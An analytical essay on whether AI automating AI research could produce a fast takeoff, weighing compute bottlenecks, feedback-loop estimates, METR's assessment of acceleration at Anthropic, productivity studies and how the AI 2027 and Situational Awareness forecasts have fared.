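Part of what looks like steady algorithmic progress may have come from running existing algorithms on more chips. The measured rate also depends on which model is the baseline. A series of growing mixture-of-experts Transformers appears to become about 63% more efficient each year relative to an LSTM. Relative to ordinary Transformers of the same size, the same series is always about twice as efficient, so this comparison shows no progress.

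If growth in computing power produced some of the past gains in AI software efficiency, the case for a software intelligence explosion is weaker. Estimates of r, the returns to software research, usually credit all of those gains to research, but the part that came from computing power would stop when the number of chips stopped increasing. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to a point set by the amount of computing power, after which AI stops improving until someone adds chips.

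They also give a reason to doubt that this has to happen. Companies expected to have more chips every year, so they had good reason to look for algorithms that work best at large scale and little reason to look for others. Automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips might find algorithms that make better use of it, as academic researchers with few chips already try to do. If the fixed supply were very large, a company could still benefit from a new design that works best on a huge cluster, but it would lose the further gains from the cluster's growth.

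Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate far beyond their experiments. Their largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, and they project the trend to training runs with vastly more computing power. When they varied the measured difference in trend by 25% in either direction, the two large changes still accounted for most of the gain. But they ran no experiments on training data, and their study stops in 2023, before models that reason at length became common. The study is good evidence that scale mattered in the past, but much weaker evidence about the algorithms an automated laboratory would discover.

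### Getting more from each experiment

Eth and Davidson, like Aschenbrenner, reply to the compute objection by arguing that better algorithms also let experiments run on less computing power. This is true of experiments on a model of a given ability. But in Whitfill and Wu's near-frontier version, a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency also makes the best models more capable, so testing an idea on one of them takes as much computing power as before. The reply therefore depends on how much researchers can still learn from models well behind the frontier.

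Gundlach and colleagues detected the Transformer's growing advantage with models far smaller than commercial ones, because they compared several sizes. A single small test would have shown that the Transformer was better but greatly understated the difference. Small tests could easily miss a design that does worse at small scale but better at large scale. Automated researchers would therefore still have to check some ideas at full size, however well they learned to predict results.

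Cutting waste could also make a large difference. At an elasticity of 0.5, 100 times the labor only doubles research output, but output rises about 18-fold if the automated researchers also run ten times as many useful experiments on the same chips. Aschenbrenner estimates that careful researchers could save a factor of 3 to 10 in computing power. But a laboratory that wastes 90% of its computing power can improve at most tenfold by eliminating waste, and only once. After that, progress slows again unless something else keeps improving.

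Of the replies to the argument that limited computing power would slow automated research, better research taste has the most room to grow, because nobody knows how much a far better researcher could learn from one experiment. Whitfill and Wu's data don't show this, since they come from companies that employed only human researchers. If taste keeps improving, thought can replace more and more computing power, and the elasticity of substitution measured for human researchers is too low for automated ones. AI 2027 relies on taste improving in this way.

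In an experiment described by Cunningham and colleagues, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress leveled off after a few thousand dollars. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at an estimated cost of $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents' results come from a single run, and the experiment tested letting existing agents work longer, not giving them better research judgment. Still, it suggests that running more copies of the same AI is a poor substitute for new ideas.

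### The strength of the whole loop

Cunningham and colleagues combine these questions in a model of AI research as a network. Each arrow has a strength, equal to the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Multiplying the strengths of the arrows around a loop gives the strength of the loop. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that needs no growth in human labor, computing power or other outside inputs, and the condition for it is:

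returns to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of software efficiency on capability > 1

The calculation uses a value of 1 for the returns to research, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. It measures capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. In past data, tripling the computing power used for training added about 7 points, and tripling software efficiency is assumed to have the same effect. With returns of 1, software efficiency can triple again at the same pace only if research effort also triples. The 7-point gain must therefore triple research effort, which means each point must raise it by about 15%.

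To see whether AI has reached this threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compare two of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 and the later Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 16 points higher. Early in that period, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later estimated that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, a 7-point gain makes research effort only about 1.9 times as large, less than the tripling needed to sustain an acceleration.

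Cunningham and colleagues point out that the fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, since it comes from the engineers' own impressions. Overall research effort also rises by less than an engineer's productivity, because research needs chips as well as people. Both points suggest the true figure is below 9%.

Other assumptions would make the loop look stronger. If software efficiency grew tenfold a year, the highest estimate, instead of threefold, the returns to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to roughly 7% a point, so the average gain of 9% would be enough. The gain per point may also have risen recently. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last 8 of the 16 points, each of those points added about 19%, which exceeds even the original threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration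 in the near future.

An acceleration could also begin and then fade. Suppose training depends on two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient makes training as a whole 1.8 times as efficient. Even if the process needed no computing power at all, overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary acceleration like this a growth spurt. They consider growth spurts likely because AI will probably help more with work that a computer can check quickly, such as making existing code run faster, than with designing new kinds of models.

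The same unevenness could confine any acceleration to a few kinds of work. AI might improve rapidly at algorithms, mathematics and code but slowly at work that is harder to check or for which data are scarce. Software progress could then accelerate without much effect on the economy. AI 2027 assumes that most of the skill carries over to other work, but the mathematics of the feedback loop does not require this.

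More revenue can strengthen the feedback loop by paying for more chips and data, as in GATE. Cunningham and colleagues say this is plainly happening already at individual companies. It could sustain an acceleration even if software improvements alone can't, but an acceleration that depends on building new data centers would be slower than one that uses existing hardware.

In a note for METR (2026), the economists Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who helped write the paper, call its calculation very loose and a first draft. They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and they say they can't rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

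Caution about continued acceleration seems right, because the estimates of r are close enough to 1 for ordinary measurement errors to change the answer, and limited computing power makes the condition for continued acceleration harder to meet. The case for a large temporary speedup is stronger, because that could happen even if the feedback loop didn't sustain itself. Automated researchers would need to save enough computing power, or choose good enough experiments, before the easy gains ran out.

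AI companies could reduce the uncertainty by running their own experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing power and comparing their progress, perhaps replacing some people with AI agents to reduce the cost. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the staff alone would achieve little but doubling both would achieve a lot, the elasticity of substitution is low, and the supply of chips is likely to limit an automated laboratory as well.

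## How much AI has sped up AI research so far

Until AI companies run such experiments, the most thorough measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from using AI in research. This speedup is larger than trials with programmers have found, but far smaller than Anthropic's employees estimate for their own work. The results differ partly because they measure different things. A trial can time a programming task, but improving a model takes more than finishing such tasks sooner.

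### Trials with programmers

*How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) timed 96 Google software engineers on a complex task typical of a large company. AI features cut the time needed by about 21%, though the margin of error was large.

A year later, METR got the opposite result. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers did 246 tasks in mature software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The study randomly allowed or barred AI for each task, and developers who could use it usually worked in a code editor running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

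The slowdown is weak evidence about current models, and it was measured among developers who knew their code unusually well. Their mistake about their own speed has mattered more since, because much of the later evidence is people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

METR tried to repeat the trial with the AI tools of late 2025. In February 2026, it reported that AI cut the time per task by 18% for developers from the first trial and by 4% for newly recruited ones. The uncertainty ranges run from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group, and from 15% less to 9% more for the second, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

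The trial also ran into a new problem because it required developers to do some tasks without AI. Bowley (2026) explains in *METR's developer productivity research* that developers had come to rely on AI so much that they wouldn't work without it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of ten hours each, and AI halves the time for five of them but doesn't help with the rest. AI then saves 25 hours out of 100. If the developer keeps those five tasks out of the study to avoid doing them without AI, the trial finds no saving. METR thinks the true speedup could be much higher among the developers and tasks that the trial missed.

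In a METR survey published in May 2026, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected that to rise to 2.5 by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they remembered how wrong the developers in the first trial had been. An early look at respondents' public work suggested that the highest estimates were exaggerated.

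### The companies' own figures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. A typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that counting lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, as HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* notes. People still have to review the code, and according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, review is now the bottleneck.

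Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, estimated how eight times as much code might affect researchers' productivity. If each line is worth as much as before, productivity more than doubles in every economic model he tried. For example, if research output grows with the square root of the amount of code, it rises to about 2.8 times its previous level. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. The estimate would be too high if AI writes wordier code than people do, or code that wasn't much needed.

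Anthropic also tests each new model by asking it to speed up the same code, which trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. This is strong evidence of progress at optimizing code, but a computer can check the result quickly and exactly. The code for a company's largest training runs also probably has less room for improvement, because engineers have already spent years on it.

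Claude has improved more slowly at research judgment. Anthropic took records of work sessions in which a researcher had made a wrong turn, showed a model the session up to that point and asked for the next step. Mythos Preview suggested a better step than the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for an earlier model in November 2025. Because every session contains a human mistake, the test shows that Claude could have prevented some of these mistakes, but not that it has better judgment than researchers in general.

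Anthropic has since begun to estimate how much of its AI research Claude "leads", meaning that people supervise only the general direction of the work. *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), an article on the Greek news site InfoCom, reports that the share rose from about 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so errors in their judgment could affect the figure, but the rise is too large to dismiss for that reason. The share does not measure how much better the next model became.

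In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI had set this goal a year earlier. By mid-August, the median user among its researchers was spending over $600 a day on AI agents, at the prices outside customers pay, and the top tenth more than $7,000. The agents worked a total of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, though as recently as May they had worked fewer hours than the researchers.

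OpenAI also found that the agents' success rate, as judged by another AI system, generally rose between January and July for both shorter and longer tasks. But over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, so a count of completed tasks leaves out some of the human work involved. This is consistent with the announcement, because OpenAI's definition of an intern includes human direction.

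Other signs at OpenAI suggest that AI is helping its researchers. They ask for technical help less often in one of the main internal support channels. Attendance has fallen at the office hours where several teams help with experiments, and one team has stopped holding them so that it can work on other improvements. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, although the company also had more computing power by then. OpenAI says overall progress probably won't keep pace with these measures.

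### What employees say about themselves

Anthropic's employees have reported much larger gains. They estimated that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive, and Cunningham and colleagues used that figure in their calculation. By October 2026, employees using the company's best internal model put the average gain at about 12 times, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

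These numbers are hard to take literally. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a fourfold gain would mean Anthropic was just as happy working without AI if every technical employee could instead do four hours of work in each hour, including in meetings and while thinking. The post calls this very unlikely.

In its May review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR concluded that a staff survey in the report provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse and people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. METR also criticized the report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it automated all of it.

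The October figure has similar problems. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that it comes from informal Slack polls that took employees little effort to answer, and that METR called it very weak evidence. Even an accurate answer would describe only one person's work. The company's research could speed up by less, because employees who all write code 12 times as fast may end up waiting for the same chips.

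### Why automating most of the work brings a smaller gain

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, and AI does 80% of the work instantly. People still need 20 hours for the rest, so the project can go at most five times as fast. If they also spend 10 hours checking the AI's work, the project takes 30 hours and goes only 3.3 times as fast.

The gain is smaller still if AI does 80% of the coding rather than 80% of all the work. If coding takes up 40% of a researcher's time, AI saves 32% of the researcher's total time, and research goes about 1.5 times as fast. A company can therefore have AI write nearly all of its code without coming close to a fivefold speedup.

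Limited computing power reduces the effect further. Take the project that goes five times as fast with AI doing 80% of the work. If labor and computing power are equally important and the elasticity of substitution is 1, five times the labor on the same chips makes software improve only about 2.2 times as fast. If software accounts for half of AI progress, and the other half comes from growth in computing power that continues at its old rate, the company's models improve about 1.6 times as fast.

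OpenAI's records suggest that its researchers have plenty of uses for additional chips. After the company restricted work on its new model Astra in August, the number of chips assigned to models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Researchers used more chips for other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. They would have had less reason to do this if the company already had more chips than its experiments needed.

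Estimating how long AI's work would have taken a person can also overstate the time saved. Epoch AI made this estimate for software that engineers built with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and warned that the result is an upper limit, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different. Suppose an engineer uses AI to make a chart in one hour that would have taken 20 hours by hand. If the chart is only worth two hours of her time, she would not have made it without AI. She has gained the equivalent of one hour, but comparing the working times gives a saving of 19.

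This may explain why the self-reported gains grew so quickly. As AI gets cheaper and better, people ask it for more things they don't really need. Their output grows enormously when measured by how long it would have taken them without AI, but its value grows more slowly.

### Research without a clear test

AI does best at tasks with a clear measure of success, but researchers also have to decide whether a result is interesting and whether the evidence supports it. OpenAI reports that its researchers now use agents for every phase of research, but that high-level planning accounts for only a tiny part of what the agents write.

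The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects this weakness to disappear soon. In a passage quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, he makes a comparison with mathematics, where AI couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 but has since reportedly solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel argues that AI research, like this kind of mathematics, has many easy gains for anyone persistent enough to look for them.

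His example is a good reason not to assume that current limits will last. But mathematicians can check a proof without expensive experiments, and computers can check some proofs automatically. AI researchers may have to train a large model to find out whether an idea improves it. The comparison with mathematics works best for AI research questions that small experiments can settle.

More agents may not make up for this. Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, reviews experiments with many agents working in parallel in his October 2026 essay *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* He finds that they can solve a large number of problems faster, but adding agents soon stops helping with harder ones. He says there is less experimental data than he would like. If he is right, OpenAI's 3.1 days of agent work for each day of human work may contribute much less than 3.1 additional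 researchers would.

### Whether progress itself has sped up

In September 2026, people drew very different conclusions from much the same public evidence. Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, argued that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, a larger shortfall than Cunningham and colleagues found. He accepted that AI was already helping to improve AI but saw no sign that the rate of progress was still climbing. He added that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be doing the same.

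In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three out of four measures of AI ability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. An invention like that can raise the pace of progress once without starting a feedback loop. If AI were speeding up its own development more and more, the pace should keep rising.

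Anthropic's Amodei, by contrast, described drastically faster progress in his September call to pace frontier AI. He can see unreleased models and internal data that Naam can't. But Anthropic reported that same month that it had found no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI, so even the evidence inside the company was less dramatic than the figures for code.

In a paper published the same month, researchers including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark warned that automating AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. They argued that full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand who now develop the most advanced models. They also wrote that a shortage of hardware, tasks that are hard to automate or diminishing returns might slow or prevent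 such a speedup.

Naam could accept most of this, because the paper is mainly about what might happen. InfoCom reports that, as evidence of how far automation has come, the paper cites Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's claim about tasks that take days. Both measure work done by AI. They show that companies are getting closer to the conditions for an explosion, but not how much faster their models are improving.

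METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 to investigate how fast its AI was improving. They interviewed about 15 employees and saw data on computing power, staff numbers and unreleased models. METR took no payment. It measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

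Including unreleased models affected the result. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi says he thinks the internal models undercut the argument that there was one jump, with Claude Mythos, and no other change in pace. He notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue this. Naam's conclusion in September may have been reasonable given the data he had, but it now needs to account for the internal models.

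METR was confident that Anthropic hadn't simply started to increase its training compute faster. This implies that the other sources of progress sped up by more than total progress did. Suppose compute growth accounted for half of the old rate of progress and continued as before. For total progress to double, the other half, which is mostly better software, has to go three times as fast.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, while other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the total pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI's contribution would be 1.2 times the old one. AI would then have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. That is just short of a doubling, so METR's estimate is compatible with what Anthropic said in September, though AI's contribution could be well above or below this figure. Ajeya Cotra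 of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy.

METR's estimate depends heavily on how one analyzes the data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analyses give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including the models of all AI developers lowers the figure to 1.4. This may be because the index understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, making the recent rise look too steep, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

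The index may also exaggerate the gain in general ability, because it consists of tasks that are easy to check, and AI has improved fastest at those. Infobae mentions another of METR's caveats, that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR allows for this in its summary, saying it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind these conclusions because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It had the right to remove any non-public information. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He said publishing what drives the speedup would show others how to go faster, and promised a report with Anthropic's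 own analysis.

METR's record is still a reason to give the conclusion some weight. METR ran the trial in which AI slowed programmers down, and it has repeatedly doubted employees' accounts of their own productivity. According to Zvi, the team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration. Its expectations are therefore unlikely to have biased it toward finding one, although it may have misread the evidence that Anthropic let it see.

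Anthropic's staff told METR that the speedup came mainly from AI assisting people rather than doing research by itself, though METR saw some signs that independent contributions would soon become more important. METR found no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation. Even if the finding is correct, progress could continue over those 12 months without accelerating further.

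Two weeks after the assessment, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were quickly getting better at skills relevant to AI research, and that these skills were getting harder to measure.

Hinton, Pachocki and the other researchers propose placing auditors inside the leading AI companies and requiring the companies to regularly report figures including the share of research that AI has automated and the rate of progress. Both figures, collected from several companies over a few years, would show how much faster progress becomes as automation increases. For example, if Anthropic's automated share rose from 26% to 60% but its models improved no faster, the remaining human work or the supply of chips would probably be limiting progress.

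## How the scenarios' forecasts have fared

So far, AI has progressed somewhat more slowly than AI 2027 predicted. Its authors' latest grading puts progress at roughly 70% to 90% of the predicted pace. Situational Awareness's predictions for 2025 and 2026 have mostly held up. Neither result is strong evidence about takeoff speed, because both documents put the takeoff in 2027 or later. A better indicator is whether AI's abilities are improving at a steady rate or an increasing one.

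### AI 2027 at about three-quarters speed

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. By their measure, 100% means that something improved as quickly as predicted and 50% means that it improved half as quickly. The results varied a lot:

| Measure | AI 2027 | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
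| Leading company's annualized revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Company valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Central curve from the April 2025 model | 104% of the predicted pace |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The best SWE-bench score started at 72% and rose by 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13. Lifland and Kokotajlo originally published a time-horizon graph that contained an error. Measured against that graph, progress on the time horizon was only 66% of the predicted pace.

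Seven of the 15 graded predictions were about computing power. To keep these from dominating the result, Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories, which gave 58% to 66%. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Their choice lowers the headline figure, but it is defensible because they are most uncertain about how much ability a given amount of compute will bring.

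They then stretched the rest of the scenario's timeline to match. In AI 2027, the takeoff starts about 21 months after publication and ends about 32 months after. Dividing both numbers by 0.65 gives 32 and 49 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in compute and staff moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. This method assumes that slower progress before the takeoff means a proportionally slower takeoff. Kokotajlo doesn't believe that, and his own median for the takeoff's length was still about one year.

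In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate to 70% to 90%. Kokotajlo used 75%, which would put the automated coder in mid-2027. At 60%, it would arrive in early 2028. The two gradings aren't fully comparable because the second drops some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores that AI had missed badly. The largest remaining error was about how much the public would care about AI. As Kokotajlo acknowledged in the comments, public attention doesn't make AI progress faster or slower, so it arguably shouldn't count toward the pace. By late November, the AI Futures Project had not published a newer grading.

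Some of the scenario's plot has been less accurate than its numerical forecasts. Lifland and colleagues think the scenario was right about coding automation in early 2026 but wrong about China, which has not merged its AI companies into one national effort. They also doubt that the leading American companies are secure against skilled criminal hackers, though the fictional OpenBrain is. These mistakes affect the scenario's account of the race between the US and China more than its forecast of how fast AI advances.

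### The prediction that lagged most

The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% figure obscures the most important result. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that AI's contribution to the speed of AI research (which they call "uplift") had advanced at only 17% of the predicted pace. A fast takeoff depends far more on that contribution than on revenue or data centers.

Kokotajlo replied that uplift had grown about as quickly as expected, but from a lower starting point. Invented numbers show how this can produce such a low grade. Suppose AI 2027 estimated that AI made research 1.3 times as fast in early 2025 and predicted 1.6 times by the end of the year, but the actual figure rose from 1.05 to 1.35. The gain of 0.3 matches the prediction, but measured from the mistaken starting point it is only 0.05, or 17% of the predicted gain. The AI Futures Project says its starting estimate was too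 high partly because METR's trial, in which AI slowed programmers down, came out after AI 2027.

The authors' reply explains the 17%, but they also concede a real delay. They now think AI was helping about as much in late 2025 as they had believed it was in early 2025, so the feedback loop was more than half a year behind. Nobody observes uplift directly, so the claim that it grew at the expected rate rests on two guesses.

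AI progress may have caught up with AI 2027's forecast in 2026 after falling behind. The scenario forecasts that AI will be speeding up algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.9 by the end of the year. If algorithms account for half of all progress, total progress would be 1.45 times as fast. METR's October assessment of Anthropic implies that AI had sped up the company's total progress by a factor of about 1.7. Zvi takes this to mean that events are several months ahead of AI 2027. They could be, but the assessment covers only one company, and reasonable changes to the analysis alter the result a great deal.

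### Situational Awareness after two years

*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) reviews eight of Aschenbrenner's predictions. It rates three as on track, one as wrong and two as open, and leaves the other two to be graded later.

Aschenbrenner expected AI to outpace college graduates by 2025 or 2026. The scorecard counts this as on track because GPT-5.4 scored about 83% on GDPval, a benchmark of knowledge work, and Claude Fable 5 scored about 80% on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark. These scores are good evidence of how well the models do on tests, but Aschenbrenner's claim was about how well they would do at work. The scorecard leaves open his forecast of an automated AI researcher by 2027 because no AI had yet shown it could carry out research from start to finish by itself.

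On compute, the scorecard relies on a June 2025 audit by Nathan Delisle. He found rough support for Aschenbrenner's trend, in which hardware and algorithms each contribute half an order of magnitude a year. Individual models fell up to half an order of magnitude above or below the trend line, which is about six months of growth at the combined rate. Investment in AI has exceeded Aschenbrenner's projections, and the scorecard rates his investment forecast as his most successful prediction.

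In the spring, revenue looked like Aschenbrenner's clearest miss. He had predicted $100 billion a year by mid-2026, and in *How did Leopold do?*, Harris (2026) put revenue at no more than $60 billion in March. But it was rising very fast. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode recorded in July, Wiblin said that Anthropic alone had reached an annual rate of $47 billion in May, and that Anthropic and OpenAI together were on course to pass $200 billion by the end of the year. If so, revenue would reach Aschenbrenner's figure only months late.

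The scorecard marks one prediction as wrong, that openly available models would fall far behind. In mid-2026 the best of them were three to six months behind the leading private ones. This weakens his case that secrecy would give the United States a lasting lead, though even a short lead could matter a great deal in a fast takeoff.

Claude did much of the research for both the scorecard and Harris's review, and both rely on public reports. Their grades for compute and spending are easier to trust than those for ability, because grading ability requires more judgment. None of the predictions whose dates have passed tests Aschenbrenner's central claim about takeoff, that automated researchers would make algorithmic progress ten times as fast.

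### Benchmarks both sides expected AI to beat

AI as Normal Technology contains few predictions that anyone can check yet. The most useful are those its authors share with the AI 2027 team in a joint statement, especially the prediction that AI would soon match experts on most existing benchmarks.

Benchmarks are quickly becoming saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the top for the results to show which is better. The leading score on SWE-bench Verified reached 81% by the end of 2025, and about half a year later models scored about as well on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test. METR's longest tasks also became too easy for the best models. Fast and slow takeoff scenarios both predicted this, so it doesn't favor either.

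Work that a computer can't grade is a better test of the disagreement between the fast and slow scenarios. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues at METR added more open-ended tasks to their tests. In one task, AI models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor said the poor results on open-ended tasks didn't surprise him.

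By contrast, Lifland and colleagues report preliminary results from an unpublished P-Zero Research study in which Claude Opus 5 equaled human experts at research taste, the skill on which AI 2027's takeoff mostly depends. Lifland now expects AI to gain taste slightly faster than he previously expected. But P-Zero tested taste on questions with checkable answers, and there is no answer key for designing a good evaluation. Both results could be right, which would mean AI can already choose well among experiments with clear outcomes but cannot decide what is worth measuring.

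### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is the most widely cited evidence that AI is improving exponentially. METR usually reports the horizon at 50% success, and estimates of how fast it grows depend on the period and on the tasks:

| Models and tasks | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to mid-2024 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Since 2023, original tasks | 165 days | 4.6 times |
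| Since 2023, larger set of tasks | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since mid-2024 | 4 months | 8 times |

The first and last rows are Wiblin's summary, and the other two come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). With the larger set of tasks, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lowering the estimates for older models and raising them for newer ones makes the trend steeper, even though the models haven't changed.

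The newest values are also the least certain. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces METR's data, lists a horizon of 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 three months later. The 95% interval for the 12-hour figure runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. The horizon at 80% success rose only from 49 to 70 minutes.

METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it had been using. Few of those tasks take people that long. Once a model completes nearly all the tasks, its estimated horizon depends on a handful of failures, so one or two more successes can change the estimate greatly.

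Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This may account for some of the earlier growth in time horizons, but the later growth, from about 5 hours to 12, is harder to explain this way.

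The comparison with people may also overstate AI's abilities. Wiblin points out that METR's human testers had never seen the software before, and that someone who knew it well might need only a tenth of the time for some tasks. If that were true of every task, all the horizons would be ten times shorter. At four months per doubling, AI would be about 13 months behind where the graph shows it, but it would be improving just as fast.

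In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that between June and October 2026 the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than AI 2027 or an extension of METR's trend would imply. This is a serious challenge because takeoff depends on how well AI does real work. But people choose which tasks to give an AI, and if they give it vaguer and harder ones as it improves, its success rate at a given length can stay level while its ability rises. METR avoids this problem by keeping its tasks the same, but they are tidier than real work. Newsroom America reports that the length of checkable tasks AI could complete was still growing exponentially in METR's November update, which added much longer tasks.

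### Epoch's capability index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which draws on about 40 benchmarks, doesn't depend on how long people take to complete tasks. According to Wiblin, the best score rose at a constant rate from 2022 to 2024, then two to three times as fast after reasoning models arrived in September 2024, though other analyses of the data show a smaller speedup. The new rate has been steady since. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues put the index at 161 and its growth at 15 points a year.

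They assume that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points to the index, so a straight line on the index means exponential growth in effective compute. On this assumption, the growth rate of effective compute has changed only once.

METR estimates that Anthropic's version of the index sped up after October 2025, but that result depends partly on unreleased models that outsiders can't test.

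### What a fast takeoff would look like beforehand

An approaching fast takeoff would appear on METR's graph as doubling times that keep getting shorter, but early on this is hard to distinguish from steady doubling. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows 16-fold in 16 months. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, it grows about 29-fold over the same period. The two results differ by less than a factor of two, while the uncertainty interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon spans a factor of 11.

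Lifland and Kokotajlo expected that, on a path matching AI 2027, the horizon at 80% success would reach about three working weeks (120 hours) by the end of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 70 minutes in February. To reach 120 hours in ten months, the horizon would have to double every month and a half. If it doubled every four months, it would reach only about six and a half hours.

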